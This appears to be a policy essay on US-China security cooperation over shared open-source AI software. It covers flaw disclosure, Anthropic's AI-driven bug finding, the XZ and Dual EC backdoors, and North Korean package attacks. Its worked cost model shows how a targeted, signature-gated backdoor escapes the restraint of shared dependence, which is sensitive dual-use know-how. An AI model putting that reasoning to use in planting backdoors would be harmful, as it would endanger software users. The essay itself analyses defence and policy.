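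In August Microsoft confirmed that it had stopped giving proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack works, to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general written description instead, and only when the public gets the fix.

Microsoft has published no proof that a Chinese member leaked the SharePoint details. The attackers might have found the flaws themselves, especially since a researcher had demonstrated an attack at a contest in Berlin in May. But Microsoft had expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The new limits make sense even if every Chinese member kept its promises to Microsoft, because the Chinese government could still demand the details. As a result of the limits, customers of the Chinese security companies now receive protection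 later.

### Flaws that AI finds

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing with about 50 partners. The project lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, to search their software for flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, based in over 15 countries. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers.

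No Chinese organisation is known to have access to Anthropic's AI model. China isn't on a Financial Times list, repeated by IDM, of 14 countries with new partners, but Anthropic would not confirm the list, and its own figure suggests that some countries are missing. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, provides better evidence. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access at a private meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Anthropic had also closed its services to majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025.

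On 12 June the US government barred all non-US nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of American companies and security staff in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It lifted the ban on 30 June. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026) relays a Semafor report that officials acted partly because they feared a group linked to Beijing had gained access to Mythos.

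Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Chinese officials worried the United States could turn Mythos into a cyberweapon. China is also developing alternatives to Mythos. Constantin (2026) reported in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that 360 Security, the company behind the 2018 iPhone attack, launched one in June. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

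Chinese developers still benefit when Anthropic finds a flaw in software they share with Americans. The flaws Anthropic (2026) had disclosed by 2 November include three in ClamAV, the antivirus program that Hugging Face runs, and one in runc, which many cloud companies use to start containers. Anthropic's list of CVE numbers included none for PyTorch or vLLM, although either could have flaws that are still secret.

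Most of the reported flaws don't have a fix yet. The May figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as Openwall (2026) quoted it, and the November figures from the dashboard itself.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers have fixed a larger share of the flaws than in May, but the number of unfixed flaws has roughly tripled. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a bleaker count from the security company VulnCheck, which found only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported.

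The totals for reported flaws are almost the same, so the disagreement is about how many have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticised the project for adding only 15 fixes between September and November. It used Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list that reveals which project a flaw is in only after the flaw's disclosure period ends. The ledger therefore probably lags behind the dashboard, which counts every patch Anthropic knows about. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September, so by that measure there were 208 new fixes over the same period. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that both counts also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

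VulnCheck's doubts about the quality of the reports are harder to dismiss. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without having an outside security company check them first. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe security flaws. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Among the flaws for which the ledger showed both ratings in September, Anthropic's model had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. So the backlog contains fewer dangerous flaws than its size suggests, but maintainers must still read each report to find them.

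Reviewing possible flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. It now offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic (2026) also admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough.

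Until maintainers fix these flaws, Anthropic, an American company, knows many possible ways to attack software that both countries use. It publishes a hash of the details of each finding in its ledger, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how anyone can check the details against the hash once they are published. Outsiders can then confirm that Anthropic didn't change its account, but a Chinese company can't use the hash to learn which of its programs are at risk.

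### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic 2026), the companies had told the US government before they told the public, and had consulted it closely on what to reveal and when. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

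Ordinary coordinated disclosure would not have worked well here because no single maintainer can repair a weakness in an algorithm. Everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has already published post-quantum standards that rely on different mathematics and can serve as replacements, and Chinese developers can adopt them too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027. The two companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but nobody outside the small group that knows the details can tell whether the signatures on software packages are affected.

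The US government now knows more about these weaknesses than Chinese companies do, and it could use that knowledge against systems that haven't switched. There is no evidence that it plans to. But American officials worry about China's 48-hour rule without proof that China misuses most of the reports it collects, and Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to this announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI did warn the whole world to switch, and there is no sign that a law like China's forced them to report. Still, in both countries the company's own government learned the details while foreign users could not.

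### Where the exchange stops

Chinese researchers already report flaws privately to American maintainers and receive fixes and public advisories in return. China's regulations permit this, and Zhou did it twice with PyTorch. The exchange becomes harder when other companies need to know about a flaw before the public does.

vLLM began sending early notices in August 2025, at first only to distributors of open-source operating systems, according to Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*. A broader version of vLLM's *Security Policy* also admits companies that run vLLM on a large scale, have an established security team or contribute regularly. They typically get the details a few days before the release. The policy has no nationality bar, so Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei could all qualify, although the team decides each case separately.

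A Chinese company that joined might have to break either its promise of secrecy or the law. CNCF's *Embargo Policy*, a template for projects in another part of the Linux Foundation, forbids members to share or hint at what they have learned until the agreed date. If the company sells a service built on vLLM, Chinese law arguably requires it to tell the ministry about a flaw within two days. An embargo shorter than two days would avoid the conflict, because the flaw would be public before the deadline, but vLLM's embargoes normally last a few days, which is slightly too long.

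Huawei sells products that work with PyTorch, so if a Huawei employee helped fix a PyTorch flaw before it was public, Huawei might have to report the flaw to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. An American who sent Huawei the unpublished details might also need a US export licence, because Huawei is on the Entity List. Maintainers can avoid both problems by leaving Huawei's engineers out until the fix is public, but those engineers are the most likely to notice if the fix fails on Huawei's chips.

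Flaws that either government keeps for its own use stay outside this exchange. A flaw that a state had planted would also stay outside it, unless someone else found and reported the flaw.

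## Whether shared dependence restrains a state from tampering

A government that planted a backdoor in PyTorch would expose its own laboratories as well as its rival's. This gives the United States and China a reason not to tamper with the software they share, even if neither trusts the other. It is a good reason not to attempt crude attacks, but a much weaker one when a backdoor activates only on chosen targets.

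### Entanglement

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye listed four things that can dissuade a state from a cyberattack: the threat of punishment, good defences, norms and entanglement. Two countries are entangled when they depend on each other so much that a successful attack would also seriously harm the attacker. Nye's example was a 2009 dispute in which China's army wanted to sell some of the country's huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would cost China a great deal, and the government sided with the bank.

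Unlike punishment, entanglement can deter a state even if nobody would trace the attack, because the attack would still harm the state's own laboratories. This matters for shared software, where an attacker can hide behind a stolen account or an invented name.

Nye also described the limits of entanglement. A precise attack on a minor economic target might do the attacker little direct harm, and North Korea has little to lose because its economy has few links to the rest of the world. Parts of the same government can also weigh the harm differently. A Chinese military hacking unit may worry less about damage to Chinese companies than an economic ministry would.

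Dependence can make conflict more likely if one side threatens to cut the other off. Trade with the United States did not stop Japan from attacking Pearl Harbor, and Nye partly blames the American embargo, which made Japanese leaders fear economic strangulation. US chip controls might have a similar but milder effect if they led Chinese officials to expect to lose the shared software too, because those officials would then have less reason to protect it. PyTorch's permissive licence makes such a loss unlikely, however.

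### A worked example

A simple formula describes the choice a state faces:

**Net gain = G − H − (p × C)**

- G is the gain from the rival's exposure.
- H is the harm from the state's own exposure.
- p is the chance that someone discovers the tampering.
- C is the cost to the state if that happens, such as retaliation, lost trust and the removal of its engineers from shared projects.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state puts a backdoor into a PyTorch release that works on every machine. The gain is 100. The state's own laboratories install the same release, and criminals or foreign spies could find the backdoor and use it against them, so the harm at home is 80. Many people could notice something odd, so the chance of discovery is 60%. Discovery would do a further 100 in harm, which makes the expected harm from it 60. The net gain is 100 − 80 − 60 = −40, so a sensible government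 would not insert the backdoor.

Now suppose the code first checks where it is running and acts only on machines that belong to a few chosen organisations. The gain falls to 70 because the state reaches fewer targets. But the harm at home falls to 5 and the chance of discovery to 20%, so the net gain is 70 − 5 − 20 = 45.

| Invented case | G | H | p | C | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that works everywhere | 100 | 80 | 60% | 100 | −40 |
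| Backdoor that works only on chosen targets | 70 | 5 | 20% | 100 | 45 |
| Works everywhere, but the state's own laboratories get clean copies | 100 | 15 | 80% | 100 | 5 |
| Works everywhere, but the state's own laboratories use a separate stack | 100 | 0 | 60% | 100 | 40 |

Targeting removes most of the restraint because it almost eliminates the harm at home, leaving mainly the risk of discovery. If the state's loss from discovery is set at 100, the chance of discovery would have to rise from 20% to 65% before the targeted backdoor stopped being worthwhile. Reproducible builds and other ways of comparing a release with its source code could therefore deter a careful state more than its own dependence on PyTorch does.

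A state could also protect its own laboratories by quietly giving them patched copies. This lowers the harm at home, but each person who handles the patched copies might compare them with the public release or talk about them, so the table uses a higher chance of discovery. Private copies also create a problem for honest governments, because a government that checks and patches its own copies for defence looks much like one that is preparing to tamper. Sending the repairs back to the public project would suggest that its intentions are honest, because the repairs would protect the rival too.

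A state with a separate national stack can attack the shared software without putting its own systems at risk. It would probably also lose less if the attack were discovered, since its engineers would no longer hold positions in the shared project. China is far from this point, as most of its developers still use PyTorch. If both countries had separate stacks, the risk to their own systems would no longer restrain either of them, though each might find it harder to get into the other's software.

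A state can also get some of the benefits of tampering without planting a flaw, by keeping quiet about one it has found. The NSA did this with a Windows flaw that also affected American computers, which shows that the risk to a state's own computers doesn't always outweigh the value of spying.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known attempt to plant a backdoor in open-source software involved XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the software engineer Russ Cox.

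| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Someone using the name Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change |
| April to June 2022 | Other accounts complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan can change the public code directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, which contains the backdoor |
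| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund warns the public |

Collin had told the people pressing him that he had long-term mental health problems and little time. The complaints probably came from fake accounts, since many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. The Intercept (2024) reported that Jia Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval.

The backdoor let the attacker run commands on certain Linux machines without logging in. It accepted only commands that carried the attacker's cryptographic signature, so a criminal who found it couldn't easily use it. A signature requirement gives a state another way to tamper with shared software while reducing the harm at home, even when the infected code reaches everyone.

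Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor largely by chance when he was testing database software and noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. By then the infected versions had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora, two popular Linux systems. Within a few more weeks, they might have been on a huge number of servers.

The patience of the operation suggests an intelligence agency, but nobody has proved that a state was responsible. Two analysts, Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger, studied the times of Jia Tan's changes and thought he or she probably worked in eastern Europe or western Russia and had tried to hide it. Another researcher suspected Russia's foreign intelligence service. Fisher and O'Donnell-Welch, two editors at the security publication Decipher, said soon after the discovery that nobody had a concrete answer about who was responsible. *Analysis on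 who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) quotes Jacob Bachmeyer, who wrote on a security mailing list that it was "a big 'if'" whether anyone could find enough evidence for a firm attribution.

The XZ backdoor therefore can't show whether shared dependence restrains states, because the attackers may have been criminals with no national laboratories to protect. It does show that discovery may harm a state less than in the worked example. Suppose investigators can convincingly blame a state for only one in four of the backdoors they find, and the state is harmed only when they do. The expected loss from the targeted backdoor then falls from 20 to 5, and the state's net gain rises from 45 to 60.

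### North Korea's attacks on packages

North Korea is the clearest recent example of a state that tampers with open-source packages. Its hackers have mostly attacked npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google describe an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library downloaded more than 100 million times a week. For about three hours on 31 March 2026, two versions of the library installed a backdoor. Google attributed the attack to a financially motivated North Korean group.

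In July, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* linked the same group, with medium confidence, to the September 2025 attacks on two other popular packages, debug and chalk. It also cited Wiz's estimate that the debug and chalk attack had affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

In June 2026 the group turned to AI software, taking over a maintainer's account and publishing malicious versions of more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, according to Microsoft (2026), which had high confidence in the attribution. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* describes Mastra as a framework for building AI agents. Developers use it to connect existing models to other software, whereas they use PyTorch to train models. Microsoft says the group's main aim is to steal cryptocurrency.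 *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers* (Arghire, 2026) reports that North Korean hackers compromised arrayref, a popular Rust package, in August.

These attacks fit Nye's expectation that entanglement would do little to restrain North Korea. The country has few software companies that would suffer, and it can spend stolen cryptocurrency whatever happens to npm. Chinese developers use npm too, so the hackers seem to have accepted the risk of harming North Korea's most important partner. The attacks are weak evidence of how China or the United States would behave, because both have far more to lose. But because of attacks like these, the two countries would need to protect shared packages even if each were certain that the other would never tamper with them.

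### Tampering linked to larger powers

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists several cases in which Chinese hackers reportedly altered software before it reached users. One target was CCleaner, a computer clean-up tool. Its owner, Avast, found that about 2.27 million people had installed the infected version in 2017, but that the attackers had sent the next, more dangerous stage of their malware to only 40 computers, mostly at technology and telecommunications companies. Any Chinese users who installed the infected version were therefore at little risk of receiving that second stage, much as in the targeted case above.

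Russia's NotPetya attack, also in 2017, was much less discriminating. The attackers infected a Ukrainian tax program, and the malware spread to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Lohn called NotPetya the costliest cyberattack up to that time. The planners may have thought Russian companies were safe because few used Ukrainian tax software. If so, entanglement failed to restrain them because they misjudged how far the malware would spread.

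The best-documented American case involves Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. It became part of a US government standard in 2006. Whoever chose two of its constants could keep a secret that let them predict the numbers. In 2013 the New York Times reported, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had put a backdoor into the standard. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA, an American security company, $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a widely used product. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The government later withdrew Dual EC from the standard.

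If these reports are right, the NSA weakened software that Americans also used, presumably because it believed that nobody else could exploit the weakness. But intruders exploited the design at Juniper Networks, an American company that had built Dual EC into its firewalls. They secretly replaced one of the constants with their own, which let them decrypt customers' traffic. Lohn reports that investigators attributed the intrusion to China. A state that thinks only it can exploit a weakness may therefore underestimate the harm at home, because another state may find a way to use it.

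There is no known public report of a state tampering with PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM or another major AI framework or serving engine. Mastra is the closest case. No one has publicly tied the fake torchtriton package of 2022 to a state, and Martin described the attacker behind October's LiteLLM release as unidentified. This record is encouraging but weak evidence of restraint, because a well-targeted backdoor is meant to stay hidden. Juniper's intruders went unnoticed for several years.

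### The case for separate stacks

If sharing software doesn't restrain a careful attacker, a country might be safer writing its own. The best argument for this is that nobody can properly vet the contributors to an open-source project. Lohn counted almost a thousand contributors to Hugging Face's code alone and thought it virtually impossible for a developer to identify everyone who had shaped a machine-learning system's components. An account name doesn't reveal a person's employer or country. A long record of good work offers little protection either, since Jia Tan built one in order to abuse it.

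AI makes such deception easier. AWS warns that attackers can now generate well-written code and documentation, along with a believable project history and an invented maintainer. In 2022 it took someone many months to establish the Jia Tan identity, but a state with capable AI agents could perhaps maintain hundreds of such identities at once. Reviewers would have to catch every one, because the state needs only one to succeed. A national stack written by paid staff would have fewer contributors, and the employer could check their identities and prosecute anyone who betrayed it.

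A rival can also exploit dependence without tampering, by restricting access. Lohn says that China began building up its own alternatives to GitHub, including Gitee, after the US Treasury made GitHub restrict access in countries under sanctions. American critics, in turn, worry that the Chinese government could force an honest engineer or company to help it. This is plausible because one module of PyTorch has a single listed maintainer, who almost certainly works for Huawei.

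Tom Cotton, the chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, took up these arguments in a letter of 17 December 2025 to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cotton (2025) called contributions from foreign adversaries, particularly China and Russia, a critical risk to national security. He cited Jia Tan, whom CyberScoop described as a suspected state hacker, and a developer in Russia who was the only maintainer of code that the Pentagon used. He also noted that Chinese technology companies were among the 20 largest contributors in one index of open-source work. According to MeriTalk, he added that Chinese law can compel companies to give the state technical help.

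Senator Cotton's letter asked the government to track where open-source code comes from and what developers in adversary nations contribute (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). By September 2026, Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). That bill is about which models people use rather than who writes the code.

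Most of Cotton's evidence shows an opportunity to tamper rather than actual tampering. Chinese companies rank high in the index because they contribute a lot, and a developer's location doesn't show that their code is malicious. The XZ backdoor was an actual attack, but nobody knows which country its author, "Jia Tan", worked in.

The Chinese government has pushed harder for separation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a directive called Document 79 told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. Chinese developers can also choose domestic frameworks and chip software. But domestic software often contains a lot of shared code. Huawei's operating system openEuler, for example, is a version of Linux. Having a domestic version gives China more control over updates, but openEuler can still inherit flaws from Linux, and its developers still benefit from Linux repairs.

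### What separation would cost

Defenders of shared software point out that anyone can inspect it. Freund could investigate his slow logins because he could examine XZ's code, and he warned the public 34 days after the first infected release. In Juniper's closed software, the unauthorised code remained for years. Two cases can't show how quickly people find backdoors in general, especially since any comparison leaves out the ones nobody has found.

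Open review also failed at first. Part of the XZ backdoor was in binary test files that few people would read, and the script that activated it was in the release but not in the public repository. Some Linux developers noticed errors in early March, but Jia Tan published a misleading fix. The eventual investigation depended on an observant engineer to start it, as well as on the code being published.

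Vetting by nationality would probably not have stopped Jia Tan, the XZ attacker, because a state can give its agent any name and apparent location. It would mostly burden people who are honest about where they work, such as Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba Cloud, who reported two serious flaws in PyTorch. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, makes a similar point about the new restrictions many projects have adopted. These reduce the number of poor submissions, but Jia Tan already had a trusted account. Chiang thinks projects lack reviewers and good control over permissions.

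Separation would make the shortage of reviewers worse. Suppose that 60 experienced people work on one project and that each independently has a 2% chance of spotting a hidden backdoor in a year. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If half of them leave to work on a separate version, the chance for each version falls to 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. With these figures, the attacker's net gain in the earlier targeted example rises from −5 to 20, which makes the attack worthwhile.

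The numbers are again invented, but the loss of reviewers would be real. About half of the contributors to the serving engine SGLang are in China. Some of those who left might have been the attackers, so a smaller project could still be safer if its remaining members were much more trustworthy. The project would need fairly reliable vetting, and it would have to keep outsiders from breaking in, which Juniper failed to do even though it employed its own developers and kept its code closed.

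Full separation would also be extremely expensive. TensorFlow alone had 2.5 million lines of code in 2021, according to Lohn. Frameworks also rely heavily on other open-source software, as Gao and colleagues point out, so a country would have to rewrite or continually check those packages too, and then keep them working with new chips and models. Lohn takes the danger of tampering very seriously but still advised the United States not to drive rivals off shared platforms, partly because those rivals would build their own.

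Requiring a second person to approve every change would be much cheaper and would apply to Americans and Chinese alike. It would have made Jia Tan's work harder, but the only other maintainer of XZ was Collin, who was already short of time. For small projects like his, the rule would help only if someone also paid for another reviewer.

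## Whether this work counts as cooperation between rivals

American and Chinese engineers already review some of each other's code. Whether that counts as cooperation between rivals depends on how cooperation is defined and on whether the rivals are the engineers, their employers or their governments, since the three behave quite differently.

### Two definitions

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, define three terms that they note scholars use inconsistently. **Coordination** means that several parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree to pursue common goals separately and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed without starting any joint work. **Collaboration** means that the parties pursue shared goals jointly,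 and their example is a testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together. **Cooperation** covers both.

Cooperation therefore requires some mutual acknowledgement, but not a treaty. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues count this as cooperation because both sides recognised the benefit of avoiding accidents, even though only one shared anything. By contrast, when a company publishes a PyTorch fix for the whole world, nobody in China has agreed to anything, and the company may not have thought about Chinese users at all.

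The political scientist Robert Keohane made a different distinction in *After Hegemony* (1984), between harmony, discord and cooperation. If each side does what suits it, ignoring the other, and this already helps the other side, the result is harmony, and nobody needs to change anything. If it gets in the other side's way and nobody tries to adjust, the result is discord. The two sides cooperate when they adjust their conduct and so make their policies more compatible.

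The adjustment can come from threats as well as promises, and it doesn't require negotiation. Keohane writes that "without the specter of conflict, there is no need to cooperate," so hostility between Washington and Beijing doesn't rule out cooperation.

Keohane's account is too loose to be useful here in one respect, because it also counts a country as cooperating when it moves towards another's preferences without caring how this affects the other. Taken literally, this means a company that began publishing its fixes purely for its own convenience would be cooperating with every rival that installed them. It makes more sense to count an adjustment as cooperation only if the actor considered the other side's wishes or likely response.

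### Four practices

| Practice | Who acts | Adjustment to the other side | Harmony or cooperation? | Coordination or collaboration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American company patches PyTorch alone | A company | None | Harmony | Neither |
| Huawei's engineers and American companies' engineers share a working group | Engineers, on their employers' behalf | They accept common rules and revise each other's proposals | Cooperation | Collaboration |
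| A Chinese researcher reports a flaw under embargo | A researcher and the maintainers | The researcher delays publication while the maintainers write a fix | Cooperation | Collaboration, but brief |
| A government refrains from planting a backdoor | A state | None that outsiders can see | Depends on the motive | Neither, unless the governments acknowledge a shared aim |

A patch that an American developer writes alone protects Chinese users as well as it would under a treaty, but it counts as cooperation only if someone in China influences it. If a Huawei engineer reports that the patch fails on Ascend chips and the American rewrites it, the two have cooperated, because the American adjusted the work to Huawei's needs.

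**The working group**, which helps makers of different chips connect their hardware to PyTorch, is the clearest case of joint work. PyTorch's *Accelerator Integration Working Group Meeting Notes* (2025) cover eight meetings between July and November 2025. Huawei engineers attended all eight, and engineers from Intel, Amazon or Google attended six. Regular meetings began at 10 a.m. Beijing time, which is evening in California.

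In November the group discussed a proposal by Dmitry Rogozhkin of Intel for deciding which chips PyTorch should describe as fully supported. Chip makers would have to publish their test results but wouldn't have to give the community hardware. Zesheng Zong of Huawei agreed to organise a trial with several makers, and Rogozhkin revised the proposal for the next meeting. Intel, Amazon, Google and Huawei all design AI chips, so each was helping to write rules that would apply to its own products.

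But the eight agendas dealt with chip support, testing and documentation, not security. A separate security group reviews advisories and recommends good practice, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Working Groups*. Anyone with PyTorch experience can join, but the foundation's description doesn't name the members, so it's unclear whether any work for Chinese companies. The best-documented collaboration on PyTorch therefore shows that engineers from rival companies can agree on rules, but is only indirect evidence that they could protect the software together.

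When Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba Cloud privately reported two flaws to PyTorch's maintainers, both sides accepted limits on what they could do with dangerous information. This is better evidence of cooperation on security, but the cooperation was between a researcher and a project, and neither government had to adjust anything.

A government's decision not to plant a backdoor is the hardest case to judge. The result is harmony if the government holds back out of self-interest, because a backdoor would also harm its own laboratories, and tacit cooperation if it holds back because it expects its rival to do the same in return. Outsiders would see nothing in either case. The rival government can't see the restraint either, which makes it hard for the two to build on it.

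By both definitions, therefore, there is cooperation among engineers, some among the companies that pay them, and not much between the two states. This fits the wider pattern in AI, where Bucknall and colleagues found a lot of academic cooperation between Americans and Chinese, some between companies and much less between governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student-journal prize essay, similarly argues that cooperation on policy has broken down while joint research on AI governance has grown.

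### Is this already cooperation that works?

An optimist can point out that Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation despite being on the US Entity List, and that three more Chinese companies followed while relations between the governments were bad. Engineers kept meeting, and maintainers kept accepting reports from both countries. Because the code is public, they could check each other's work without trusting each other's motives. On this view, if rivals can work together through years of sanctions, they can presumably do so elsewhere.

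Several organisations hold a similar view. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Collaboration is a Global Endeavor* (2020), published during an earlier dispute over Chinese apps, stressed that the foundation's members in many countries wanted to keep working together. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Without Borders*, a report from a Chinese open-source conference, presents DeepSeek's success as an example of collaboration that helps AI developers worldwide. Neither document discusses the security of AI software. No published work appears to argue that securing this software already proves rivals can cooperate.

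Some of the support also comes from interested parties. Huawei's *The risks of fragmenting open source* promotes a Linux Foundation warning about political threats to open source, and discloses that FutureWei, Huawei's American research company, sponsored the work. Huawei and the Linux Foundation would both lose members, customers or influence if the projects split, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

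The argument is weaker on whether the cooperation would last. In August 2024 the OpenTofu project, which makes an open-source tool for managing cloud systems, blocked Russian internet addresses from its repository and barred Russian developers from contributing, according to The New Stack's *Open Source Is Not Local Source, and the Case for Global Cooperation* (2025). The Linux kernel project took a narrower step that October when it removed Russian maintainers. Years of joint work did not protect the people affected in either project. American and Chinese engineers have worked together under the Entity List, but they haven't faced a ban like OpenTofu's.

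### Or a by-product of commerce?

If the United States and China were close allies, Huawei would still want PyTorch to run well on its chips, and American companies would still repair the software their own products use. If the participants would do the same things without any rivalry, their conduct is weak evidence of how rivals behave. On this view, the governments merely tolerate an exchange that benefits their companies, mostly by leaving published code outside their export controls.

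The companies' explanations support this. Fred Li of Huawei told the Linux Foundation that Huawei helped start the working group because it wanted to make many kinds of computing power widely available. ChinaTalk describes closer integration with PyTorch as one of three parts of Huawei's strategy for getting around the advantage CUDA gives Nvidia.

Chinese coverage of Cambricon's board seat is even more openly competitive. The title of 凤凰网's *刚刚，寒武纪拿下PyTorch最高席位，与英伟达同桌* (2026) celebrates Cambricon's place at the same table as Nvidia. The article treats the seat as a chance for Chinese chip makers to shape a framework they previously had to adapt to. It overstates the seat's influence, because the foundation's charter keeps the board out of technical decisions. It is more convincing on why Cambricon submits its changes to the public version of PyTorch. A private version would be quicker to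 write, but Cambricon would have to repair it every time PyTorch changed. The article reports that Cambricon has contributed to seven of PyTorch's main modules.

Other sources describe the wider relationship similarly. Caixin Global's *China, US Remain Bound in AI Race Despite Trade Tensions, Insiders Say* (2025) reports that investors and scholars at a Lisbon conference saw open-source models, business incentives and the movement of talent as holding the two countries together. The newsletter Interconnected's *From Race to Co-opetition* takes a position between this view and the optimistic one. It finds real cooperation in open source and academic research, citing a study in which 12% of the AI papers examined for 2022–2024 had both American and Chinese authors. But it also describes companies in each country taking the other's published work and building on it, which it considers normal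 in open source. None of these sources applies the argument specifically to security.

A commercial motive doesn't rule out cooperation, however. Keohane expected each side to pursue its own interests, and under his definition they cooperate if each adjusts to the other. Intel and Huawei did so in the working group. The word "tolerate" also describes Beijing's position poorly, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage this work. *Open code, closed system* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, describes open source as part of China's effort to build technology that can withstand American sanctions.

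The commercial explanation is still the best guide to what companies will do next. It predicts that they will assign engineers to chip support, because that sells chips, and leave much of the security work to whoever will pay for it. The Chinese members' public promises to PyTorch fit that prediction well.

### Or an exposure that nobody manages?

Agreements between rivals usually specify what each side may do and how the other can check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues use as an example, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. The treaty limited how sharp the sensors could be and let the observed country inspect the aircraft before it took off. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on shared software. Neither government has a complete list of who writes the code its companies rely on, and the two have not agreed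 how to respond if one suspects the other of tampering. A critic could argue that calling this cooperation wrongly implies that the governments have examined the risk and chosen to accept it.

In a December 2025 letter, Senator Cotton described open source as a community that "assumes that contributors are benevolent" and complained that the United States doesn't monitor its reliance on such code. He also cited a July 2025 memorandum in which Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said that the department would not buy software susceptible to adversaries' influence. Read strictly, that policy could cover PyTorch, since a Huawei engineer appears to maintain one of its modules. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it was unclear at the time whether the White House's new cyber strategy would address open source.

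Cotton was writing about open source in general and didn't discuss whether anyone had mislabelled it as cooperation. Nobody seems to have argued in print that AI software has been mislabelled this way.

The projects manage some of the exposure through code review, private reporting and PyPI's rules for publishers, though the critic is right that the states don't manage it together. A project can also involve both exposure and cooperation. When Zhou reported a way to attack PyTorch to its maintainers, they had to trust Zhou not to misuse it, and the report made their users safer. Removing Chinese contributors would end that help while leaving American users exposed to stolen accounts, careless maintainers and North Korean hackers.

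### Whether the name would help

Some people want to call this work cooperation openly. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) proposed a working group of American and Chinese experts on open-weight models, which could start by sharing concerns and good practice without a treaty. In November Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued for continued dialogue with China on AI. His reason, quoted in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026), was that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents attacking its water systems either. With a recognised name, the work could be easier to fund, and officials might be more likely to remember to protect it when they write new export rules.

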